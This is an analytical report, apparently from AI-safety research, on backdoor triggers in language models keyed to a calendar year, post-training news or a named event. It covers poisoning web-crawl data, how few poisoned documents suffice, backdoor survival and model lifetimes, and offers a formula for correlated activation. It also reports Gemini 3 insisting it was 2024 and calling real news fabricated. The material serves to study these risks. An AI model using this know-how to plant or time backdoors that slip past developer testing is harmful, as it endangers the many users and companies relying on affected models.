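# Backdoor triggers keyed to a calendar year, to post-training novelty or to a news event: which would activate many language models at once?

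## Backdoors, knowledge cutoffs and the lifetimes of deployed models

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer can test it at length and find nothing wrong. An outsider can try to create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that models trained on it learn something the outsider chose.

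Researchers usually study triggers that somebody has to type or paste in, such as an odd string of characters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English and French models whose developers built in two harmless backdoors for research. One sequence of characters makes the models switch from English to French, and another from English to German.

Time can also serve as a trigger. Nobody then has to send the model anything unusual, because ordinary use eventually supplies the condition. Three designs of this kind differ in what the condition refers to:

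- An *absolute-date trigger* depends on the calendar: a model might, for example, answer in rhyme whenever the date in its instructions falls in 2035 or later.
- A *post-cutoff-novelty trigger* depends on where the model's own training data ends: a model might answer in rhyme whenever a user shows it any news more recent than that.
- A *named-event trigger* depends on one specific, widely covered event: a model might answer in rhyme whenever its input reports the first crewed landing on Mars.

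A trigger keyed to a calendar year, to post-training novelty or to a news event could in principle activate backdoors in many models, perhaps within a short period. The number depends partly on how many models were trained on the same poisoned text, and partly on which of them are still running when the trigger condition is met.

### How one source can reach several developers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant. Pretraining is more exposed to tampering by outsiders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that its pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, and that anyone can therefore publish something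 that might end up in a model's training data.

Many developers also draw on Common Crawl, a free archive that has copied large parts of the web since 2007. It became one of the most important sources for generative AI after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% of DCLM and FineWeb, three large collections for training open models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces an older collection, C4, to the same archive.

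Commercial developers also train on text from Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists it as a source, and OpenAI lists it for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 too. The same archive has supplied training text to successive OpenAI models and to models from other companies, with no sign that this text carried anything harmful.

Outsiders can only partly check this overlap. European Union law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says these must list all large publicly available datasets. In practice, the summaries vary. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes the model's primary source only as publicly available material from the internet. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Irish research group AIAL, counts 80 published summaries and another 46 models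 that appear to need one but for which the group could find none.

A backdoor could also pass from one model to another. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), so any backdoor in the older model could have carried over. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It is much less clear whether a backdoor could spread through training text, since a backdoored model writes ordinary text when its trigger is absent.

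Text in a shared archive does not automatically reach every model that draws on the archive. When Graf and colleagues simulated the path from web page to training set, the filters of one standard pipeline discarded about 19 in 20 of the pages with planted text that reached them. A page can also reach only models whose developers collected data after it appeared, although it may then stay in circulation for a long time. OpenAI's own crawling for GPT-6 Astra, for example, goes back to about March 2013.

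### How much poisoned text a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, because the amount of poisoned text needed would grow with the size of the dataset. If the percentage were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model trained on 260 billion.

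Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) and found it wrong for the simple backdoor they studied. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they repeated the test with half and with double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every configuration three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

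The trigger was a fixed text string that made the models output gibberish. To test whether the backdoor worked, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 indicates that the output has visibly broken down. With 250 documents or more, models of every size ended training with increases above 200. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every model size.

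The 250 documents, roughly 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet had about the same effect on both. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training text. If this holds more widely, a single batch of poisoned text could affect both large and small models, whatever other data their developers used.

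The number 250 may well not apply to triggers based on time. A fixed string looks the same every time, but a model with a date or event trigger would have to recognise a condition that people express in many ways, and the experiment does not show how many examples that would take. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to produce.

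The models were also small. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times what the 13-billion-parameter model received. Even Inkling-Small, the smaller of two models that Thinking Machines Lab announced together, has 276 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Further training can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, which it did almost every time. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell, at a different pace in each of the three variants they tried. They did not draw a general rule from three cases. A backdoor whose trigger lies in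 the future can weaken this way only until the developer freezes the model for release.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and other work on that question points in more than one direction:

- Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect after post-training, but a backdoor meant to switch off safety training did not last.
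- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and more strongly in the larger ones.
- Graf and colleagues saw the reverse trend with size. They planted a preference for one company over another, which is not a backdoor because it needs no trigger, and post-training removed proportionally more of it from larger models.

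The last result comes from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters and concerns a different kind of effect, so it does not refute the finding of Hu and colleagues. However, it makes extrapolating from either result to a leading commercial model risky. A backdoor could survive post-training in such a model, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability.

### Four dates in a model's life

If several models carried the same backdoor, four dates would determine which of them could ever be exposed to the trigger. The stated cutoff is when the training data ends, according to the developer. The release date is when people can start using the model. The replacement date is when the developer offers a newer model in its place, and the retirement date is when the developer stops answering requests to the old one.

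Three current models show how these dates fall. These and the other commercial models mentioned with them only illustrate timelines, and nothing suggests that any of them is compromised. The dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's model card, except for OpenAI's release dates, which come from endoflife.date, a community-edited site that tracks how long products stay in service.

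| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Newer version | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 | Not before 9 June 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | None announced |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 2026 (date of model card) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No date in the model card |

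All three were about four months out of date when they were released. The gap varies, though, because a developer may release several models with the same cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 at different times, but according to its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* they all have a cutoff of January 2026. Four of its later models share a cutoff of June 2026.

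A model's effective cutoff, meaning the date up to which tests show that it knows events, can also differ from its stated cutoff. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's training summary mentions some data collected as late as 6 August. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the European release of Muse Spark at 8 April 2026 and the end of its data at June 2026, which makes sense only if Meta kept training the model after release. xAI collected data for Grok 4.5 up to June 2026, released it in Europe on 14 July, and describes it as "continuously refined" on newer data since then.

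### Replacement, retirement and downloadable models

Models usually stay in service after their successors are released. Anthropic has released two successors to Claude Fable 5 and now classes it as a legacy model, but customers can keep using it until at least June 2027.

The retirement table in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a fair picture of how quickly models are usually retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Opus 4.1, whose version number carries the date 5 August 2025, got its notice on 5 June 2026 and was retired on 5 August 2026, a year after its version date. Claude Opus 4.5 will be retired on 22 January 2027. The "not sooner than" dates for other models are minimums. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026 and is still active. As a result, Anthropic is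 running models with at least four different cutoffs at the same time, from July 2025 (Haiku 4.5) to June 2026.

OpenAI's models tend to last somewhat longer. The company promises six months' notice before it retires a general model and three before it retires a specialised variant, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. GPT-5, released in August 2025, will shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, will shut down on 14 January 2027, after thirty-two months, although OpenAI gave only three months' notice for it.

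These dates apply only to particular channels. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud, two services through which businesses rent Claude models, set their own retirement schedules. GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app on 11 March 2026, but software developers can use it until 1 April 2027. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its official shutdown. A retired model could also return, since Anthropic preserves the weights of its old models (the learned numbers that make up a model) and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

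A developer cannot control when a model with downloadable weights is last used, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, adapt it and pass it on. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, and endoflife.date lists no end of support for either. Even if OpenAI stopped supporting them, a company could still use gpt-oss-120b on its own server in 2035 to answer questions about that year's news, with training data that stops before August 2025.

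## What it means for many backdoors to activate at once

When one model starts to misbehave, its users can usually switch to another while the developer looks for the fault. Switching helps much less if the other models start misbehaving in the same week. Several developers would then have to look for the cause at the same time, possibly using coding and monitoring tools that run on the affected models.

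### Why simultaneous failures are harder to handle

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made a general form of this argument in *What failure looks like*. He describes a society that relies on automated systems for much of its business, law enforcement and military power. Occasionally one of them fails badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run. Society recovers from these isolated failures, but as it hands over more control, it eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in response and make the disturbance worse, which would push more systems into situations unlike those in their training data and cause them to fail too.

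Christiano's post is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and it concerns AI systems that have come to seek influence for themselves, not systems with planted backdoors. In his scenario each failure helps cause the next, whereas backdoors with the same trigger could activate together even if the models never interacted. The point about recovery still applies, because people usually repair a broken system with the help of working ones.

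A common cause also weakens an objection that Richard Ngo raised in the comments on Christiano's post. Ngo pointed out that the world might be equally unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination is not always necessary, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords. Backdoored models would need no coordination, because the same date or news event would trigger each of them separately.

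Insurers already worry about a related problem, in which an AI provider's failure causes losses for many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but cannot easily price such losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers track how much of their business depends on the leading AI models, and that they model catastrophes with "correlated triggers" as well as failures at a single provider.

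*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes failure at one provider from failure across several. A fault in one popular model can disrupt thousands of companies, but they may be able to switch to a competitor. If several models fail together, the competitor's model may have the same fault.

Even without backdoors, switching suppliers may help less than people expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the failures of language-model agents in financial markets were often correlated across companies. Failures were more correlated between two highly capable models from different developers than between two weaker models from the same developer. The paper attributes the correlation to assumptions the models share, and leaves open whether the pattern occurs outside finance.

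### Correlated exposure to a hidden rule

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) applies similar reasoning to backdoors. Matsuoka focuses mainly on agents, which are models that can use software tools to, for example, edit files or send messages. If many organisations run agents with the same dormant backdoor, a single signal could activate all of them. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure and argues that it invalidates the usual assumption that failures are independent. Recovery could also be harder, because the agents that do the damage may have access to the backups.

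A hidden rule does not lead to widespread damage by itself. In Matsuoka's analysis, six conditions must all hold:

- The rule is present in the system.
- It survives until someone or something activates it.
- An activating signal arrives.
- The agent has permission to act.
- Something valuable is within its reach.
- Containment and recovery fail.

The rule and the signal must also reach enough systems to matter. A time-based trigger makes the signal easier to deliver, but it doesn't give an agent more permissions. A model connected to a company's files could delete them, while the same model limited to chat might only produce strange text.

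Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which a dormant implant went on to cause correlated damage. Matsuoka also found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model.

No public case covers the whole path from planting a backdoor to its activation in many models at once, so the threat remains hypothetical, but some real incidents cover part of that path. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. The release carried the instruction to users, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The instruction was added to software rather than learned by a model, so the incident mainly shows that trusted distribution channels can spread harmful instructions. The lack of a complete public case is only weak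 evidence that no dormant backdoors exist, because a backdoor that has never activated would not have caused an incident to document.

### Four meanings of "at the same time"

Matsuoka does not claim that the systems would all activate at exactly the same moment. How close together they would have to be depends partly on what "activate" means, and four ideas are easy to confuse. The backdoor that makes models answer in rhyme from 2035 onwards can illustrate them:

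- *Eligibility.* A deployed model is eligible if ordinary use can now meet the trigger condition. Any model still in service on 1 January 2035 becomes eligible that day. This depends only on dates, so it applies whether or not the model actually learned the backdoor.
- *Onset.* This is the moment at which a deployed model becomes eligible. A model released in 2036 has its onset on its release date, because the condition already holds by then. A model that its developer retires for good in 2034 never has one.
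- *Firing.* A backdoor fires when a particular request contains the trigger and the model shows the hidden behaviour. An eligible model that has the backdoor might still go for weeks without firing if nothing in its input mentions the date.
- *Overlap.* Models overlap when many of them are eligible at the same time, whenever each one's onset was.

Synchrony is the degree to which many models' onsets fall within one short period. Two imaginary groups of ten models each show how much it can differ from overlap and from firing. In both groups, every model has the backdoor and handles a tenth of the group's requests.

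In the staggered group, one model becomes eligible each month and all of them stay in service. By the tenth month all ten are eligible, so the overlap is complete. The synchrony is low because successive onsets are about a month apart. If one request in ten contains the trigger, each onset adds one percentage point to the share of requests that activate a backdoor, until the share reaches 10%.

In the same-day group, all ten models become eligible on a single day, which is the highest possible synchrony, but only one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and activates a backdoor. Backdoors in the staggered group eventually fire 10,000 times as often.

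The staggered group is not always more dangerous. The first backdoor to activate could expose the problem while the other nine models are still unaffected, a chance that the same-day group does not offer. But ten odd answers in a million might pass for ordinary errors. Timing and volume both matter, and a single number cannot describe both.

### Two measures

The simplest measure of synchrony is the largest share of the compared models whose onset falls within any one seven-day period. This share is 10% for the staggered group and 100% for the same-day group.

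The total should include models that never become eligible. Otherwise, a trigger that made only one model out of ten eligible, because the other nine had already left service, would score 100%. Measuring over a week is a convention. Over a year, the staggered group would also score 100%, so a fair comparison must use the same period for every trigger.

This measure treats a model with a few thousand users the same as one with hundreds of millions. It also ignores how often the trigger appears. A second measure corrects for both: the jump in the share of all requests that fire, meaning the largest rise within any one week. It requires an estimate of the firing share on each day:

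Firing share at time *t* = the sum, over all models, of usage share × probability that the model learned the backdoor × signal share at time *t*

In symbols:

F(t) = Σ uᵢ(t) × pᵢ × sᵢ(t)

- F(t) is the expected fraction of all requests, across every model, in which the backdoor fires at time *t*.
- Σ means that the terms for all the models are added together, with *i* standing for each model in turn.
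- uᵢ(t) is the usage share, the fraction of all requests that go to model *i* at that time. It is zero before release and after the model's last use.
- pᵢ is the probability that model *i* learned the backdoor and still had it when its developer finished training.
- sᵢ(t) is the signal share, the fraction of model *i*'s requests that contain the trigger. It is zero before onset.

The formula assumes that the backdoor activates every time the trigger appears. If a model's backdoor activates only half the time, that model's term should be half as large.

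### Where the numbers could come from

Usage share is the easiest of the three inputs to observe, although no single source covers every model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. They found that usage can shift quickly. Chinese models with downloadable weights made up as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024, but nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Some new models gained a substantial share within weeks of release.

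The firing share can therefore jump without any new onset. Suppose a backdoored model is already eligible and its share of all requests grows from 1% to 10%. If its signal share stays the same, its contribution to the firing share grows tenfold. A measure based only on onset dates would not show this increase.

The OpenRouter figures are only a rough guide to usage shares elsewhere. They cover one platform up to November 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues, who produced them, work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. They measured tokens, while the formula uses requests, and a model that people use for long coding tasks will have a larger share of tokens than of requests. The data also exclude copies that people run on their own machines.

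The probability of learning is much harder to estimate, and the poisoning experiments on small models do not provide a figure for a leading commercial model. Signal share depends on the trigger and on what people use the model for. A model used to summarise news will receive reports of a major event far more often than one used to translate old contracts.

Matsuoka declines to multiply the conditions for damage into a single estimate because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. The formula covers only whether a backdoor fires, not the harm that follows, but the same difficulty limits it. With invented or uncertain inputs, it can compare two triggers under the same assumptions but cannot forecast how many requests a real backdoor would affect.

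### A worked example

Suppose model A handles 30% of all requests and has a 20% probability of having learned the backdoor, while model B handles 10% of requests and has a 50% probability. After onset, the trigger appears in 5% of A's requests and 2% of B's. The remaining 60% of all requests go to models that cannot carry the backdoor, and this example leaves those models out of the count of onsets.

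Model A contributes 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003.

Model B contributes 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.001.

The expected firing share is the sum, 0.004, or 0.4% of all requests. If both onsets fall on the same day, the firing share jumps by 0.4 percentage points. The first measure is then 100%, because both models have their onset in the same week.

Now suppose that B's onset comes three months after A's and nothing else changes. Both models are still eligible at the end, and the firing share still reaches 0.4%. The first measure halves to 50%, but the largest jump falls by only a quarter, to 0.3 percentage points, because model A accounts for most of the firing.

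The 0.4% is a probability-weighted average of four values. Each model either has the backdoor or does not, so the firing share after both onsets would be one of those four. Their probabilities depend on whether the two models' chances of having the backdoor are linked. The last column of the table shows the strongest possible link, in which A has the backdoor only if B does. That could happen if both developers collected the same poisoned text but A's training was less likely to implant the backdoor.

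| Models with the backdoor | Share of all requests that fire | Probability if the chances are independent | Probability with the strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| A only | 1.5% | 10% | 0% |
| B only | 0.2% | 40% | 30% |
| Both | 1.7% | 10% | 20% |

Both columns of probabilities give the same average, 0.4%, but the link doubles the probability that both models have the backdoor, from 10% to 20%, and makes it more likely that neither does. The formula alone does not show this effect of correlated exposure. Two triggers could therefore have the same expected firing share while one carried a much greater risk of a large failure.

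### If few models learned the backdoor

Synchrony makes little difference to the expected amount of firing if hardly any models learned the backdoor, and the formula accounts for this through pᵢ. If pᵢ falls to 1% for both models in the example, the expected firing share drops from 0.4% to 0.017%. If no model learned the backdoor, the share is zero.

The share of onsets within one week does not change in either case, because it depends only on dates. A high share means the trigger could reach many models together, even if few of them would respond.

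Many models can still fail at once even if each has a low probability of having learned the backdoor. If ten models each have a 10% probability of having learned it, on average one of them has it. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that five or more models have it is about 1 in 600. But if the models either all learn it from the same text or all fail to learn it, the chance that all ten have it is 1 in 10.

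Real models would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Shared sources of training text would correlate their chances of learning a backdoor, while differences in filtering and post-training would weaken the correlation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from different developers may also share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. This doesn't mean they would learn the same backdoor, but it would be hard to justify treating their chances as fully independent.

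The objection has more force for comparisons between triggers, because models may find some triggers much harder to learn than others. If every trigger were equally easy to learn, the probability of learning would cancel out, and a trigger that produced twice as much firing as another at a probability of 50% would also produce twice as much at 1%. But suppose one trigger makes ten models eligible on the same day, with a 1% probability that each has learned it, while another makes them eligible one at a time over ten months, with a probability of 20% for each. With equal usage and the same signal share after onset, the slower trigger's first onset alone would add twice as much to the expected firing share as all ten of the faster trigger's onsets.

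## Triggers keyed to a stated calendar year

An absolute-date trigger depends on the date in a model's input. That date usually comes from the system prompt, which contains instructions that a company places before the user's message and that users normally do not see. Researchers have trained backdoors that respond to the date, and Matsuoka counts temporal indicators among the demonstrated or plausible triggers.

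A calendar year seems the most obvious trigger for activating many backdoors at once, because whoever writes the poisoned text chooses the year in advance and every model that learns from the text learns the same year. However, some models may never receive the date, and those that do may not all respond to it in the same way.

### "In 2035" and "in 2035 or later"

The backdoor in the earlier example makes models answer in rhyme in 2035 or later. A narrower version would work only during 2035. On 1 January 2035, both versions make every model then in service eligible. They differ in when eligibility ends and in how they affect models released after that date, as four imaginary models show.

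| Model in service | Eligible if the trigger is "in 2035" | Eligible if the trigger is "in 2035 or later" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2033 to June 2034 | Never | Never |
| March 2034 to June 2036 | 1 January to 31 December 2035 | 1 January 2035 to June 2036 |
| May 2035 to July 2037 | May to December 2035 | May 2035 to July 2037 |
| February 2036 to April 2038 | Never | February 2036 to April 2038 |

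Overlap falls to zero when 2035 ends with the narrower trigger, but it can keep growing with the open-ended one, because new models are eligible from release and older ones stay eligible until they leave service. Only the second model in the table has its onset on New Year's Day, so the synchrony of this group is 25% with either trigger. A group of models that were all in service that day would have a synchrony of 100%.

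Developers are more likely to catch the open-ended version in later models. Anyone who tests a new model in early 2036 with the real date will activate the trigger in every test, and would probably notice the rhymes. Models released before 2035 are therefore the most likely to enter service with the backdoor undetected.

### The argument for a simultaneous start

The argument that a calendar year would activate many backdoors at once rests on four premises:

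1. All models share one calendar.
2. Every model receives the current date.
3. Every model reads that date correctly.
4. Every model learned the same rule from the poisoned text.

If all four held, every model in service on 1 January 2035 would begin to rhyme that day, regardless of its developer or training cutoff. The backdoors would also fire very often, because a company that puts the date in the system prompt includes it in every request. The signal share could therefore approach 100%. In the earlier worked example, the trigger appeared in 5% of model A's requests, and the model contributed 0.3 percentage points to the expected firing share. If the trigger appeared in every request, model A would contribute 6 percentage points.

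The first premise is almost exactly true. A new year takes about 26 hours to reach all the world's time zones, well within the report's seven-day window for measuring synchrony. A computer with a badly set clock could miss the change, but that would affect only individual machines.

### Which models receive the date

Companies often give models the date automatically. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps use a system prompt to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, so a model that receives the date in the app may not receive it in other software.

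OpenAI has supplied the date through its API as well. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer. When a system prompt told the model to speak French, it gave the same answer in French.

The company that hosts a model can also add a date that the model's developer did not include. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 has no date in its chat template, which is the code supplied with a model to arrange a conversation into the form the model expects. But Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, got the correct date from Qwen3 when they used it through OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access.

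People who run a downloaded model on their own machines depend more on its template. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined six open models whose templates all insert a date. Five take it from the clock of the computer that prepares the request. The sixth, for Llama 3.1, inserts 26 July 2024 unless the surrounding software supplies another date. A company could therefore run Llama 3.1 in 2035 and tell it in every request that the year is 2024. The templates for IBM's Granite 3.3 and Mistral Small put the date in a default system message, so the date disappears when a customer replaces that message.

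Stale dates occur in practice. Zahran and colleagues found that the saved prompts from a public leaderboard's test of Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024 gave the date as 26 July.

Two copies of one model can therefore behave differently on 1 January 2035, with one rhyming in every answer and the other answering normally, if only the first is given the date. Requests without the date lower the signal share in the formula for the firing share. Suppose 70% of a model's requests come through an app that always supplies the date, and half of the rest also contain it. The signal share is then 85%. The second premise isn't true of every model, but a large jump can occur even so.

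### Whether models read the date correctly

A model that receives a date can still behave as though it were a different year. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), which uses two measures of the year a model treats as current.

The stated year is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers asked in ten different wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

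The tense-implied year is inferred from the verb tenses a model predicts. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2060 there", it is more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will". The researchers checked the years in order and took the first for which the present and future forms were together more probable than the past forms.

They then tried to change both years with a system prompt. They prepared two versions of OLMo2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. One had ordinary post-training, and the other was post-trained with a system prompt that gave the current year as 2023, so that it could learn to use such prompts. The researchers told each version that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250, for 351 target years in all.

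| Result over 351 target years | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with a year in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated year exactly right | 50.7% | 94.6% |
| Average error in the stated year | 6.82 years | 0.45 years |
| Tense-implied year exactly right | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The second version learned to state almost any year it was given, but the year its tenses implied hardly changed. When the system prompt gave the year as 2041, the model stated 2041, but its tenses implied 2024. When the prompt gave 2223, it stated 2223, but its tenses implied 2023. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the few correct results, about six of the 351, can only have come from target years in that range.

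Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave target years to nine other open models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The stated year was exactly right for 23% of targets in Gemma 3 4B, the lowest score, and for 100% in the three largest Qwen3.5 models. Size alone did not explain the difference, since Gemma 3 scored 98.6% with 12 billion parameters and 29.6% with 27 billion. The tense-implied year was right for 53.3% of targets in the largest Qwen3.5 model and for fewer than 40% in each of the others.

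The low scores for the stated year probably overstate how often a date trigger would fail. The test required the average of the answers to match the target exactly. If nine answers were 2035 and one was 2023, the average would round to 2034 and count as a failure. A trigger for "2035 or later" only requires the model to place the date in 2035 or any later year. The first version of OLMo2-1B stated 2039 when the prompt gave 2041, which would still be late enough to activate the trigger.

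Even so, the same supplied date may affect models differently, and its effect may vary across one model's behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year for every target, but its tenses implied the right year for only 1.1%. If a backdoor in that model depended on the same information as the stated year, a system prompt with a 2035 date would activate it. If it depended on whatever determines the model's tenses, the same prompt might have almost no effect. A backdoor could also respond to the year's digits as plain text, in which case neither score would help much in predicting whether it activates. The researchers did not plant any backdoors, so their results cannot show which of these is most likely.

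They looked for the internal source of each year. In OLMo2-7B, a larger version of the model, the choice of tense depended mainly on how the model processed the year in the sentence. They found no consistent pathway for the stated year, and the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question. So there may be no single internal representation of the date that every date backdoor would depend on.

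*Date Fragments* (2025) traced how models such as Llama 3 determine whether a string of digits is a valid date. The models had no separate calendar module and relied on learned associations between patterns of digits, which favoured standard Western formats and contemporary years. A year that is still in the future when a developer trains a model will be less common in the training data than recent years, so the model may handle it less reliably. Companies' templates also use different date formats, such as "14 Jul 2026" and "2026-07-14".

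A model may also read a date correctly but reject it. Storyboard18, a news site, reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not get Gemini 3 to accept that it was November 2025 while its search tool was off. The model kept replying that it was 2024 and that the news articles he showed it were fabricated. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions fell by 36.5 percentage points when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, mostly because the model refused to answer. But when they kept the day at 14 July and tried more than 50 years, accuracy on the same questions never fell by more than 5.2 points. Models therefore seem to reject dates inconsistently, and rejecting a date would not necessarily protect a model from a trigger, because the date is still in its input.

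### Whether models learn the same rule

Models that read the date in the same way could still have learned different rules from the same poisoned text, because a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. One model might learn to rhyme only in 2035 and another from 2035 onward, and in ordinary use the two would behave the same until 1 January 2036. A third might learn to rhyme in any year of the 2030s and so start too early.

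Models that share training text can still place a boundary in time differently, as measured by the year their verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested three sizes of Pythia trained on the same collection. The tenses of the two smaller models implied 2020, and those of the largest implied 2019. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B were trained on the same two collections, and their tenses implied 2023 and 2024 respectively. When the researchers added a month to the prompt, the gap between the OLMo2 models widened to five years, with the smaller model's tenses implying January 2024 and the larger model's implying January 2029.

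These models inferred their boundaries from all their training text, in which nobody had marked a particular year. Models might agree more closely on a rule that names the year.

If errors made the models respond from different years, the firing share would rise in several jumps instead of one, each still on 1 January. Suppose ten equally popular models all have the backdoor, and 80% of their requests contain a date. Each model can then add 8 percentage points to the firing share. If all ten respond from 2035, the share jumps by 80 points that New Year's Day. If three respond from 2034, six from 2035 and one from 2036, the share jumps by 24 points in 2034, 48 in 2035 and 8 in 2036.

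### Models that receive no date

Some requests contain no date, so strictly speaking they cannot meet an absolute-date trigger. But a model given no date still behaves as if the current year were some particular year, and a backdoor might respond to that assumed year.

The year a model assumes follows its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured 13 open models that had only been pretrained, and found that the year implied by a model's use of tense differed from the year its data ended by 0.85 years on average. The year a model states is set later, during post-training. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers to the ten requests had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, all ten answers were 2023, the most frequent year in the post-training data.

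To check that the data caused this, the researchers repeated the post-training with every year in the data moved by a fixed amount. They did this eight times, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model stated was within one year of the shifted target in all eight runs, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the target in only one.

A model that never receives a date would therefore stay in roughly the year of its training data for as long as it remained in service. Its backdoor would not start on 1 January 2035, and onset would depend on when developers replaced one generation of models with the next. Suppose that three successive models have the rhyming backdoor, that none of them receives a date, and that the backdoor responds to the assumed year:

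| Release | Assumed year | Rhymes if the trigger is "in 2035" | Rhymes if the trigger is "in 2035 or later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2034 | Never | Never |
| 2036 | 2035 | From release until retirement | From release until retirement |
| 2037 | 2036 | Never | From release until retirement |

The first model could still be in use in 2040 without ever having rhymed. The second would start rhyming a year late and, with the narrower trigger, would continue after 2035 ended. Developers release their models at different times, so the onsets would be spread over months or years and synchrony would be low. If the developer's own tests left out the date, the second model would also rhyme during those tests, and the developer might never release it.

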